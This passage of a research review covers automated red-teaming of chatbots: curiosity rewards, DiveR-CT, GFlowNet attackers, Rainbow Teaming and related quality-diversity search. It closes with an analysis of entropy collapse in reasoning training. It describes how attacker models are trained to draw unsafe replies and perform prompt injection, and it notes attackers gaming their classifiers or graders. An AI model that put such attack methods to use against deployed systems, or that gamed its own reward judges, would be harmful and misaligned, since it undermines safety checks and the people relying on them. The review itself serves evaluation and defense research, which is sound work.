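The most prominent result came from LLaMA2-7b-chat, a Meta chatbot trained on human preferences to avoid toxic replies. Meta had reported a toxicity rate of 0% on a standard set of prompts, using a classifier trained to detect implicit hate speech. Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts that drew replies the same classifier rated as toxic. MIT CSAIL publicly described the method as having quickly drawn toxic responses from a "safe" chatbot.

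The examples printed in the paper look rather different:

| Subject of the question | What the chatbot replied | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a cat is a good friend | Cats cannot be friends with humans | 99% |
| Being a doctor | The user is a language model and cannot become one | 94% |
| A film about a man born into a family of women | The question is logically contradictory | 93% |
| Whether a dog shares its house with another pet | Dogs and cats cannot live in the same house | 91% |
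| The life of a Chinese cook | A Chinese cook has no personal life | 88% |
| Playing college football | College football is not a real activity | 51% |

The reply about the cook is demeaning, though it reads more like confusion than malice. The others are wrong or condescending, but few people would call them toxic. The chatbot had standing instructions to explain why if a question made no sense. The attacker found odd questions that triggered this instruction, and in many of the replies the chatbot denies that some person or animal can do something. A classifier trained on subtle insults probably misclassifies such denials as contempt.

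A developer would still want to know that a chatbot gives such answers. But their fault is that they correct the user too much, and the method was supposed to measure toxicity.

If this run generated 40,000 prompts, as the main instruction-following runs did, the 196 are about 0.5% of them. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 200 would produce about as many even if the chatbot was never toxic. The novelty reward makes such errors harder to notice. Plain reinforcement learning would tend to settle on one of the classifier's mistakes and repeat it, which anyone reading the output would spot. With a novelty reward, the attacker moves on to the next mistake, so its output looks like a broad collection of faults in the target.

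Hong and colleagues also asked 16 people (themselves and coworkers) to spend five minutes each trying to provoke the same chatbot. None of their 100 prompts drew a reply that scored above 0.5, which the paper takes as a sign of automation's strength. But people trying to provoke hateful text have little reason to ask about cats, and at a success rate of 0.5%, 100 attempts would all fail about 61% of the time.

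To check for overfitting, the researchers compared their main classifier with others on Dolly's replies. Its scores correlated at 0.95 and 0.92 with those of two other toxicity classifiers, but GPT-4 agreed with its verdict on only about 75% of replies. Classifiers built for the same job can share mistakes. Perez and colleagues had already warned that a flawed classifier may produce many false positives, in which case other classifiers or people should check what it flags.

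### Thresholds and near neighbors

In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) changed the curiosity design by turning toxicity and fluency into thresholds. They argued that the difference between toxicity scores of 0.96 and 0.83 means little when the classifier is imperfect. The weight on each threshold rises while the attacker's average falls short and drops once the average meets it. After that, more toxicity adds no reward, and the attacker can improve its reward only through the remaining terms, mainly novelty.

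They also compared each prompt with its 16 nearest neighbors in the memory instead of with all of it. Suppose the memory holds 10,000 prompts and the attacker finds an outlier with a similarity of 0 to all of them. After it repeats the outlier 100 times, the average similarity to the whole memory is still only about 0.01, so the 101st copy earns almost the full novelty reward. With 16 neighbors, the average similarity reaches 1 after 16 copies, so the next copy earns no novelty reward.

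At matched success rates of about 87%, Self-BLEU diversity was 0.57 with the curiosity method and 0.75 with DiveR-CT. Mean embedding distance was only slightly higher with DiveR-CT (0.38, against 0.36), while a rescaled Vendi score was 0.110, against 0.076. In an ablation at a lower success rate, comparing prompts with the whole memory again raised the mean distance but lowered the other three diversity scores, which again shows the weakness of average distance.

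Zhao and colleagues then rescored the prompts with a toxicity classifier not used in training. The success rate of plain reinforcement learning fell sharply, and the drop was generally larger for attackers trained to reach a higher success rate. DiveR-CT's success rate fell less, as expected if maximizing a classifier's score also means learning its quirks. An attacker is rewarded only for the kinds of failure its classifier recognizes. When they trained with a newer classifier that covered more kinds of harm, DiveR-CT found cybersecurity attacks that had not appeared before.

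### Separating the goal from the attack

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, took much of the work of finding variety away from the attacker. In this OpenAI project, a language model first generates a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for judging success. The attacker then makes several attempts at one goal. From the second attempt on, part of its reward depends on how much the new attempt differs from the closest earlier one:

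$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t < T} \cos\big(s(p_t), s(p_T)\big)$$

Here $p_T$ is the new attempt, and $s(p)$ is the embedding of an attempt $p$ after a projection removes the directions that encode the goals. The remaining directions should mostly encode style and tactics.

The total reward multiplies its parts, whereas the curiosity objective adds them. A completely new but useless prompt can therefore receive a high reward when the parts are added, but almost none when they are multiplied. One factor penalizes length, because the researchers noticed that the attacker could increase its diversity by adding arbitrary text.

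They trained attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo and ran each method three times. In this table, an attack counts as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply.

| Method | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity method | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
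| Generated goals, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Generated goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, rewarded for style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The curiosity method's success rate had a spread of 42 points across runs, and Beutel and colleagues found its attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite their diversity score. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because their version of the method kept only the last ten batches in memory, so an older prompt could count as novel again.

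A larger problem with their own method is that the attackers mostly learned to set off the moderation classifier and ignore their assigned goals. When the researchers counted an attack as successful only if it achieved its goal, the success rate was 15% with one attempt and 3% with several. So the high success rates in the table don't show that the attackers could achieve each generated goal.

The design worked better on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the target reads. No general classifier applies there, so the goal's own question was the only measure of success. The success rate rose from 2% without training to 42% with several attempts. With the style reward it was 35%, but style diversity rose from 0.50 to 0.62. Beutel and colleagues caution that an attacker can succeed by exploiting the grader instead of the target.

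### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to sample each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If two prompts have rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, it should write the first three times as often as the second, while ordinary reinforcement learning would tend to drop the second altogether. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained an attacker this way by minimizing

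$$\big(\log Z + \log \pi(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2$$

where $Z$ is a learned estimate of the total reward of all possible prompts. The loss is zero when $\pi(x) = R(x)/Z$. Their reward multiplies a toxicity term by the prompt's probability under a reference model, which gives the same kind of target distribution as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The practical difference is that a GFlowNet can keep learning from stored prompts, so it is less likely to forget a rare success.

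The researchers found it hard to balance toxicity and fluency, so they added a second stage. They kept every prompt that passed a threshold on both and trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate all of them equally.

With Google's small Gemma-2b-it as the target, plain reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time, but it had converged on nearly identical prompts, which failed on nine of ten other chatbots. The GFlowNet alone succeeded 12% of the time. The two-stage method succeeded 85% of the time, and 23% to 77% of its prompts also worked on the other chatbots, depending on the chatbot.

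The curiosity method had a 0% success rate. It also had a 0% success rate against LLaMA2-7b-chat, the target of the 196 prompts, this time with Meta's Llama Guard as the classifier. Its prompts were more diverse than those of the two-stage method, with an average cosine distance of 0.85 compared with 0.68, but the two-stage method succeeded 63% of the time. This wasn't an exact repeat of the original experiment, and Hong and colleagues had warned that the novelty weights may need tuning for each target. Still, the result adds to the suspicion that the original count of 196 depended heavily on one classifier.

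Zhao and colleagues object that the GFlowNet approach relies on 3,003 curated starting prompts and provides no incentive to search for new kinds of attack. Later work found a similar limit.

### Work since 2025

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) report in *Active Attacks* that attackers trained with novelty rewards or GFlowNets still settle into a few easy categories. They print three GFlowNet prompts that are near-paraphrases of one request about privacy. Their remedy is to periodically train the target model to refuse everything the attacker has found so far, then restart the attacker from its original state. If the target learns to refuse the whole category, paraphrases no longer earn a reward, so no similarity measure is needed to detect them.

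Researchers compared the new method with an ordinary GFlowNet by testing each one's attacks on a target trained to refuse the other's. The new method succeeded in 31.28% of attempts and the GFlowNet in 0.07%, though the new method took only 6% longer to train. *Diversity seeking techniques for red teaming large language model* describes a simpler related method, which blocks the reward for prompts the attacker has already discovered.

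Gibberish remained a problem, so Kwon and colleagues set the reward to zero when the least likely tokens in a prompt are too improbable under a reference model. Checking only those tokens prevents a long fluent passage from offsetting a garbled one. With this filter and a more stable training loss, the number of unique attacks rose from 17 to 134, at a success rate of 92%.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that adding a diversity term sometimes produced a better attacker and sometimes made the training run collapse. Without the term, the trained models' successful attacks were on average slightly less varied than the untrained model's. The researchers saw little reward hacking when language-model judges scored many different goals, and more when a single automatic detector scored one goal.

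The most recent work tries to reward new strategies directly. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that attackers can satisfy diversity terms by rewording a few strategies, while their coverage of unseen attacks levels off. It keeps an evolving dictionary of strategies and rewards attacks that use strategies not yet covered. *CoFiBreak* (2026) points out that embedding distance mixes up an attack's method with its request. Its reward uses a language model to assign each attack to a strategy on a list. The method found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful fine-grained strategies as the best rival. But the list is fixed before training, so the reward can't account for strategies missing from it. Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method that searches a grid, also fixes its categories in advance.

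## Does searching a grid of categories produce prompts that differ in substance?

Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions of different kinds instead of a single best one. A person lists the kinds that matter, and a program then looks for a good example of each. Most versions for text build up a collection of texts without changing the language models' weights, so only the collection has to be varied, not a policy.

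### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

The best-known algorithm of this type is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user chooses a few features, called axes, and divides each one into categories. For a walking robot, the axes might be height and weight. Every combination of categories is a cell, which holds the best solution found so far for that combination. After placing a few starting solutions, the program repeats four steps:

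1. Pick a stored solution at random as the parent.
2. Change it to make a new solution, which is called mutation.
3. Measure the new solution's quality and work out its cell.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it beats the occupant, and otherwise discard it.

When the items are text, a language model can both rewrite and judge them. Some versions choose the target cell first and prompt the model to rewrite the parent to fit it. Suppose someone wants notes asking a flatmate to wash their dishes. The axes are tone (polite, funny or stern) and form (question, statement or rhyme), which gives nine cells. The search starts with one polite question, "Could you please wash your dishes tonight?"

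| Step | Parent | Target cell | New note | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polite question | Funny statement | "Your dishes have been here so long that they owe rent." | Empty cell, so the note goes in |
| 2 | Funny statement | Stern statement | "Your dishes have paid no rent. Remove them today." | Empty cell, so the note goes in |
| 3 | Stern statement | Funny statement | "Ha ha, your dishes are dirty." | The judge prefers the occupant |
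| 4 | Funny statement | Polite question | "Could your dishes please pay rent or move out?" | The judge prefers the new note, which replaces the first one |

Three of the nine cells are now full, so coverage is 33%. A second common measure, the QD score, adds up the quality $f$ of the best solution in each cell:

$$\text{QD score} = \sum_{\text{cells } c} \max_{x \in c} f(x)$$

If the three notes have qualities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the score is 2.4 out of a possible 9.

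In step 4, an idea from one cell improved the note in another. Researchers call such ideas stepping stones, and they are the main reason to search the whole grid at once. But all three notes now make the same joke about rent. The search could fill all nine cells with notes that make this joke and still get the maximum coverage score.

With the grid, writing random strings is no longer an easy way to earn a novelty reward. A random string can fill an empty cell, but it can't create new cells, and any sensible text that the judge prefers will replace it. Protection against gibberish therefore depends on the judge as well as the axes.

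### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied this search to red-teaming. Its grid had ten categories of risk, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten styles of attack, so it held up to 100 prompts. A mutator model rewrote the parent prompt once for the new risk category and once for the new style. The target chatbot answered the resulting prompt, and a judge model compared that answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The search kept whichever prompt drew the more harmful answer. The judge voted several times, with the two answers in both orders, because language models tend to favor the answer in one position.

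The program chose a target cell before the mutator wrote each prompt. Choosing first let the program concentrate on cells with weak prompts and stopped the mutator from neglecting whole categories. It also meant that the search never checked whether a prompt belonged in its cell. One of the two classifiers used for evaluation, Meta's Llama Guard, did check that the reply violated the assigned risk category, but neither classifier checked whether the prompt used the assigned style.

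After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 rated about 92% of the prompts as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against two less cautious models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The full search beat a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that mutated prompts only within their own cell, which supports the idea of stepping stones. All four targets are now old. In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran their own version against ten newer models, and its success rate ranged from 0.5% to 73.5%. Samvelyan (2024) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, that the method helped test and improve the safety of the Llama 3 models.

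The researchers also searched for trivia questions that a small model would answer worse than a larger one, using topic, question word and length as axes. For example, the small model answered "USS Enterprise" when asked for the name of the ship in *Moby-Dick*. The search covered 97% of the cells and had an average quality of 0.91, compared with 90% and 0.79 for writing each question from scratch. Coverage includes failures, because an unsuccessful question could fill an empty cell with a quality of 0.1, while a successful one had a quality of 1. If the averages are over filled cells, about 90% of those cells held a successful question, compared with 77% for the simpler method.

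### Can one prompt fill many cells?

The categories overlap, so a single prompt with small changes could fill much of the grid. To prevent this, Samvelyan and colleagues discarded any new prompt whose wording was too close to its parent's, as measured by BLEU. This removed about 24% of the mutated prompts. They also ran the search without the filter. In this table, lower numbers mean more variety on every measure except the success rate. The compression ratio measures how much a zip program can shrink the collection, and repetitive text shrinks more.

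| | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 92% | 99% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| BERTScore | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Compression ratio | 3.10 | 6.35 |

Without the word-overlap filter, the search reused its most effective prompts across cells. The grid alone therefore did not keep the prompts distinct, and much of the variety in wording came from the filter. The filter would let through a paraphrase of the same idea. It also compares a prompt only with its parent, so two rewrites of one parent could still be nearly the same. Removing the filter changed BERTScore, which is closer to a comparison of meaning, much less than it changed Self-BLEU.

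Samvelyan and colleagues justify stepping stones by arguing that a prompt that works for one kind of harm often works for another after small changes. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) had similarly argued in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the best solutions in different MAP-Elites cells probably have much in common and occupy a small part of the space of possible designs. This similarity helps the search find solutions quickly, but it also means that 100 full cells may show far fewer than 100 separate weaknesses.

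Near-copies are informative too, since a prompt that works in every risk category reveals a general weakness, but a developer should count the near-copies as one fault.

### How far can the judge be trusted?

Four of the Rainbow Teaming researchers labeled 100 replies as safe or unsafe. GPT-4 agreed with a researcher's label 81% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 83% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore about as reliable as another person on the broad question of whether a reply was safe.

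Optimizing against a classifier made it less reliable. In one test, the researchers replaced the pairwise judge with Llama Guard's estimated probability that a reply was unsafe. Compared with the pairwise judge, this raised success as measured by Llama Guard but lowered it as measured by GPT-4, and the prompts looked worse to the researchers. The search also slowed once scores reached the maximum of 1, because no new prompt could beat those already in the grid. A pairwise judge has no such ceiling, since it can always prefer one answer to another.

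Stricter definitions of success gave much lower figures. The researchers used the same attack styles to generate 1,000 prompts for 100 specific harmful behaviors from a public benchmark. Llama Guard counted 66 successes and the benchmark's own classifier counted 8. PAIR, an older method that refines one prompt at a time, had 14 and 1 successes, respectively, when it used the same mutator model. In a separate cybersecurity search, an automatic test rated every prompt in the grid as successful against each of four models, but human experts put the success rates between 80% and 94%.

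### What did training on the prompts change?

If the prompts differ in substance, training a chatbot to refuse them should protect it against a wide range of attacks. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B. They trained the chatbot to refuse the prompts from 12 of the grids, then tested it on the 300 prompts from the other three. The success rate of those prompts fell from 92% to 0.3%. The success rate of PAIR, a different attack method, fell from 14% to 0%, which suggests that the protection extended beyond prompts from the same search. The chatbot's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point.

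The 300 test prompts came from the same categories, mutator and target as the training prompts, so they were an easy test. When the researchers ran the search again on the retrained chatbot, it found attacks that worked in 39% of the cells, even though the training data had contained 12 prompts for every cell. Coverage of the original grid was therefore a poor measure of how many different attacks each cell could contain.

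### Stories and poems

Bradley, Dai and colleagues had already used MAP-Elites for creative writing in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023). Their method, QDAIF, asks a language model whether a text is good and which category it fits. One task was to write short stories about a spy and a politician, with axes running from romance to horror and from a happy ending to a tragic one. Another was to write opinions about eating vegetables, from negative to positive. The program calculated each text's position on an axis from the probabilities the model gave to opposing labels, such as "positive" and "negative".

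QDAIF had a clear lead in QD score when the language model judged the samples. Six coauthors and colleagues then rated samples without knowing which method had produced them. The human QD score in the table adds up the quality ratings for each category they recognized, and higher is better.

| Method | Human QD score | Quality out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt with three examples | 0.767 | 4.13 |
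| The same examples in random order | 0.696 | 3.50 |
| Search for quality only | 0.650 | 3.53 |
| Growing pool of examples, no selection | 0.606 | 3.30 |
| QDAIF | 0.772 | 3.90 |

By these ratings, QDAIF was no better than sampling many times from one fixed prompt. Each row is based on only 15 texts, so the gap of 0.005 is not meaningful. The comparison may also understate QDAIF's advantage because, for every method, the researchers picked texts from different parts of the axis where they could. A method that seldom wrote a happy ending could still have its one good example in the sample.

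Human quality ratings generally rose with the language model's ratings, but not when the model's score was between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect reward hacking, with some phrases raising the model's rating but not the reader's. An embedding-based judge did worse. Its highest-scoring texts came to resemble the search query "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods", and in a matched pair of runs, readers rated them 1.7 out of 5, versus 3.2 for texts chosen with the language model's feedback.

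For poetry, the researchers used GPT-4 and a grid of five genres and five tones. Over 200 iterations, QDAIF reached a QD score of 130 out of 250, compared with 76 for writing 200 poems without guidance and 99 for repeatedly rewriting one poem. But naming a random genre and tone in each request, without any search, did about as well as a version of QDAIF that gave the same guidance. When the categories have names and the model follows instructions well, direct requests can produce much of the variety. With an older version of GPT-4, the search did better than direct requests.

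The stories could also neglect important features that were not axes of the search. When the axis ran from a heroic spy to a heroic politician, many stories concentrated on the hero and neglected how the two characters dealt with each other. Any writer given that prompt would care about their relationship, but it was not an axis, so neglecting it did not lower the diversity measure.

### More prompts per cell

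Rainbow Teaming's grid held at most 100 prompts. In *RainbowPlus*, Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) removed this limit by keeping every prompt whose estimated probability of drawing an unsafe reply was above 0.6. Against one 8-billion-parameter model, the search collected 10,418 unique prompts on average, or about 100 per cell. On one dataset, a version of RainbowPlus that kept only the best prompt in each cell succeeded 95.55% of the time, compared with 54.36% for their run of Rainbow Teaming.

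The extra prompts could show how much variety each cell contains, but Dang and colleagues did not measure it. They calculated diversity only for the version with one prompt per cell, because Self-BLEU was too slow for the full collection. That version scored about 0.84, similar to Rainbow Teaming. The remaining 10,000 prompts could all differ in substance, or they could be a hundred rewordings of each cell's prompt. RainbowPlus also returned to scoring prompts with a safety classifier, which Samvelyan and colleagues had found easier to exploit than pairwise comparison. The final evaluation used a larger classifier from the same family, and the two may make the same mistakes.

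Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, used a grid instead of word or embedding distances to train attackers by reinforcement learning. In their method, the program asks an attacker for a prompt $x$ in risk category $c$ and style $s$, the target replies with $y$, and the reward is

$$r(c,s,x) = \mathbb{E}_y\big[p(c \mid x,y)\; p(s \mid x)\; r(x,y)\big]$$

The first two factors are the probabilities, according to judge models, that the result fits the requested category and style. The third is the probability that the reply is unsafe. If all three are 0.9, the reward is 0.73, but if the style probability drops to 0.1, the reward falls to 0.08. The reward therefore depends on style, which Rainbow Teaming did not check.

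The method raised coverage by 27.63% over earlier training methods. However, the same judges assigned prompts to cells in both training and evaluation. No specialized classifier for attack style existed, so the first experiments used a general model with only 3 billion parameters to identify it. Coverage would still rise if the attackers learned to write prompts that this model mistook for a given style.

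### Removing the cells and finding the axes

A natural response to missing categories is to add more axes, but the grid grows very quickly. With ten categories per axis, two axes give 100 cells and seven give ten million. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, replaced the cells with distances. Each solution has a quality $f_i$ and a position $b_i$ in the space of features, and gets credit for nearby positions that fades with distance. In practice they maximize an approximation:

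$$\sum_i f_i - \sum_{i<j}\sqrt{f_i f_j}\; e^{-\lVert b_i-b_j\rVert^2/\gamma^2}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how far apart two solutions must be to count as different. Two solutions of quality 1 score nearly 2 if they are far apart. If they are copies, they score 1, the same as one alone. Poor solutions pay little for being close together, so they can improve first and spread out later.

The method avoids arbitrary borders between cells and works better with many features, but someone still has to choose those features. It also requires calculating how a tiny change in a solution would affect its quality and position. This is possible for the mathematical function and images in the experiments, but the method can't be applied directly to prompts because they consist of separate words.

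Other recent work changes what the search groups. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) evolves attack strategies instead of the wording of prompts, which makes the results easier to interpret but narrows the search. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) has no grid and groups prompts by how similar their text is. Its groups can include kinds of prompt that nobody listed, but two prompts that express the same idea in different words may end up in separate groups.

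A program could also learn the axes from the solutions it has already found, as several projects outside red-teaming have done. Bradley and colleagues object that learned axes may have little to do with the differences people find interesting, and suggest asking a language model to propose axes instead. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) takes a related approach in robotics, sampling many possible axes and measures of quality instead of relying on an expert to design them.

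Bradley and colleagues tested one part of their proposal with the spy stories. They began with a single axis, either genre or ending, and added the other after 1,000 of 2,000 iterations. The final QD score was close to that of a search that used both axes from the start, and well above that of a search that never added the second. This suggests that a search can add an axis partway through without restarting. The researchers wrote both axes themselves, though, so the experiment did not test whether a language model would have thought of the relationship between the spy and the politician.

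## Why does training for reasoning drain a model's randomness?

RLVR narrows the policy even though its automatic checks don't favor familiar text the way human raters do. A model's entropy usually falls most of the way to zero within a few hundred updates.

### How far and how fast entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report the broadest measurements in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. They trained 11 open models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two-thirds of the training changed entropy and accuracy very little.

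Several later experiments use Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's open mathematics model. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that entropy fell from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero, with most of the drop within 50 steps. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an entropy of 0.37 nats before training and 0.018 after it. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 88% and 12% has an entropy of 0.37 nats. At 0.018 nats, the more likely token has a probability of about 99.7%.

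These figures are averages over every token in an answer, and many tokens, such as the second half of a word, are almost fully determined by the text before them. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that entropy is higher at words that steer an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", and at steps where a model checks or corrects its own work. A fall in the average may therefore mean that the model has fewer points at which its reasoning could change direction.

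### Why likely tokens become likelier

A model gives each token $a$ a raw score $z_a$, and the token's probability $p_a$ is proportional to $e^{z_a}$. Suppose an update changes each score by a small amount $\delta_a$. Tokens whose scores rise by more than the average gain probability, and the others lose it:

$$\Delta p_a \approx p_a(\delta_a - \bar\delta)$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average change, weighted by probability. Since the probabilities must still add up to 1, the formula for entropy gives a first approximation of its change:

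$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \Delta p_a \log p_a = -\text{Cov}(\log p_a,\ \delta_a)$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy therefore falls when an update mostly raises the scores of tokens that were already likely. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, $\delta_a = \eta\, p_a A_a$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $A_a$ is the token's advantage. This gives the result of Cui and colleagues, who built on a derivation by Jiacai Liu:

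$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}(\log p_a,\ p_a A_a)$$

The same product of probability and advantage widens the gap between two equally good answers in Sinha and colleagues' equation.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and only one of them leads to a correct answer. The table shows one update with a step size of 1. The first number in each pair is for the more likely token.

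| | Likely token is correct | Unlikely token is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Advantages | 0.1 and −0.9 | −0.1 and 0.9 |
| Changes in score | 0.09 and −0.09 | −0.09 and 0.09 |
| Covariance | 0.036 | −0.036 |
| New probabilities | 0.915 and 0.085 | 0.883 and 0.117 |
| Entropy before and after | 0.325 and 0.291 | 0.325 and 0.362 |

The formula predicts a change of 0.036 nats in either direction, close to the actual changes of 0.034 and 0.037. When the unlikely token is correct, entropy rises until the two tokens are equally likely, where it peaks at 0.69 nats. Further training makes the correct token the likelier one and lowers entropy, which ends up low once the model has fully learned to choose that token.

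Penalties have the opposite effect from rewards. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalizing a likely token raises entropy, while penalizing an unlikely one lowers it, because most of the lost probability goes to tokens that were already likely. Likely tokens make up most of what a model samples, so rewards should lower entropy overall and penalties should raise it. Jin and colleagues tested this by training on only one kind of token at a time. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats with only rewarded tokens and at 0.88 nats with only penalized ones.

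The covariance could in principle be negative, but it tends to be positive because the answers a pretrained model considers most probable are usually right. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout and closely tracked the rate at which entropy fell. It was larger on easy problems than on hard ones, where a model's most probable answer is often wrong.

A small number of tokens have a very large effect on entropy. At the first training step, the average covariance per token was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. The top half averaged 0.152, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146. The updates that lower entropy and those that raise it therefore nearly cancel out, and the collapse comes from the small difference between them. The top 0.2% of tokens, which averaged 3.11, add about 0.006 to the overall average, twice its value.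 Without them, the average would have been negative and entropy would probably have risen.

### Does accuracy have a price in entropy?

Cui and colleagues found that entropy $H$ and accuracy $R$ on held-out problems moved together so regularly that two constants could describe a whole training run:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 1. Accuracy is then 25% at an entropy of 0.4 nats, 45% at 0.1 nats and 50% at zero. Because entropy can't fall below zero, accuracy can't exceed $b - a$, and a model whose entropy has reached zero would gain nothing from more training.

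The researchers used the relation to predict the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy over the next 200 training steps from only the first 36. At the final step, their error was 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in code. The relation's constants stayed about the same under three reinforcement learning algorithms and changed smoothly with model size.

The good fit doesn't show that losing entropy produces the accuracy. Both quantities change quickly and then level off, and a smooth curve can connect almost any two quantities that do so. Jin and colleagues separated the two by using an adjustable entropy bonus to hold Qwen2.5-Math-7B near its starting entropy of 0.37 nats. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition exam, still rose and ended higher than in a run whose entropy collapsed. The ceiling therefore applies at most to runs without entropy control. Cui and colleagues state this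 condition and add that teams using other models or outside data have seen different patterns.

### Clipping limits and reused answers

Generating answers is slow, so GRPO usually splits each batch of answers into parts and makes one update with each part. After the first update, the remaining answers come from a slightly outdated policy. GRPO limits the resulting error with clipping, which uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. A rewarded token stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds $1 + \epsilon_{\text{high}}$, and a penalized token stops once its ratio falls below $1 - \epsilon_{\text{low}}$. Both $\epsilon$ values are usually 0.2.

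When both limits are 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one batch, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. The upper limit therefore mainly blocks rewards that would raise entropy. In *DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe, Yu, Zhang and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. This small difference compounds, so after ten batches at the limit, the rare token would have a probability of 0.118 instead of 0.062. Xu and colleagues later confirmed the mechanism by estimating how each clipped token would have affected entropy. Most tokens clipped at the upper limit would have raised it, while most clipped at the lower limit would have lowered it.

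Jin and colleagues varied the limits and the number of updates per batch while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics tests.

| Upper limit | Lower limit | Updates per batch | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| 0.28 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 4 | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.047 | 42.2% |
| None | None | 4 | 0.067 | 45.0% |
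| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.023 | 44.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.118 | 44.1% |

Raising the upper limit was the only change that prevented the collapse. It multiplied the final entropy by 30 but lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

Reusing answers makes entropy change faster in whichever direction it is already moving. More updates per batch made entropy fall faster with equal limits and rise faster with the higher upper limit. However, a run with one update per batch makes only a quarter as many updates in total, so some of its remaining entropy may reflect less training.

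Other teams disagree about how much fresh answers help. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026), GRPO removed nearly 90% of the entropy. RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that uses each batch for a single update, removed considerably less. Xu and colleagues saw almost the same collapse with one update per batch as with eight, but their single-update run also used a learning rate 2.8 times higher. Petrenko and colleagues argue that fresh answers prevent the amplification of entropy loss but not the underlying loss. Both results are consistent with this argument.

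### Narrow data and rounding errors

The choice of training problems also affects how far entropy falls. Jin and colleagues trained the same model on all or part of a set of 17,000 mathematics problems, with one update per batch. Entropy ended at 0.118 nats with the full set, 0.029 with 616 problems chosen at random, and 0.024 with 616 problems from nine clusters of similar ones. They conclude that less diverse data makes the collapse worse. But most of the difference came from the number of problems rather than their similarity, and the model also sees each problem more often when the set is small.

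Training on the 616 clustered problems gave an accuracy of 45.1% on a typical attempt, slightly above the 44.1% from the full set. But the chance that at least one of 64 answers was correct fell from 74.4% to 69.6%.

Petrenko and colleagues traced part of the problem to rounding. To save memory, most training software stores numbers in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The software rounds the logarithms of two probabilities, subtracts one from the other and converts the result into the ratio used for clipping. Rounding errors don't average out after this conversion. If the error is equally likely to be 0.03 up or down, the ratio is about 0.05% too high on average. Rewarded tokens then reach the upper limit too early and penalized tokens reach the lower limit too late, which is the reverse of DAPO's change.

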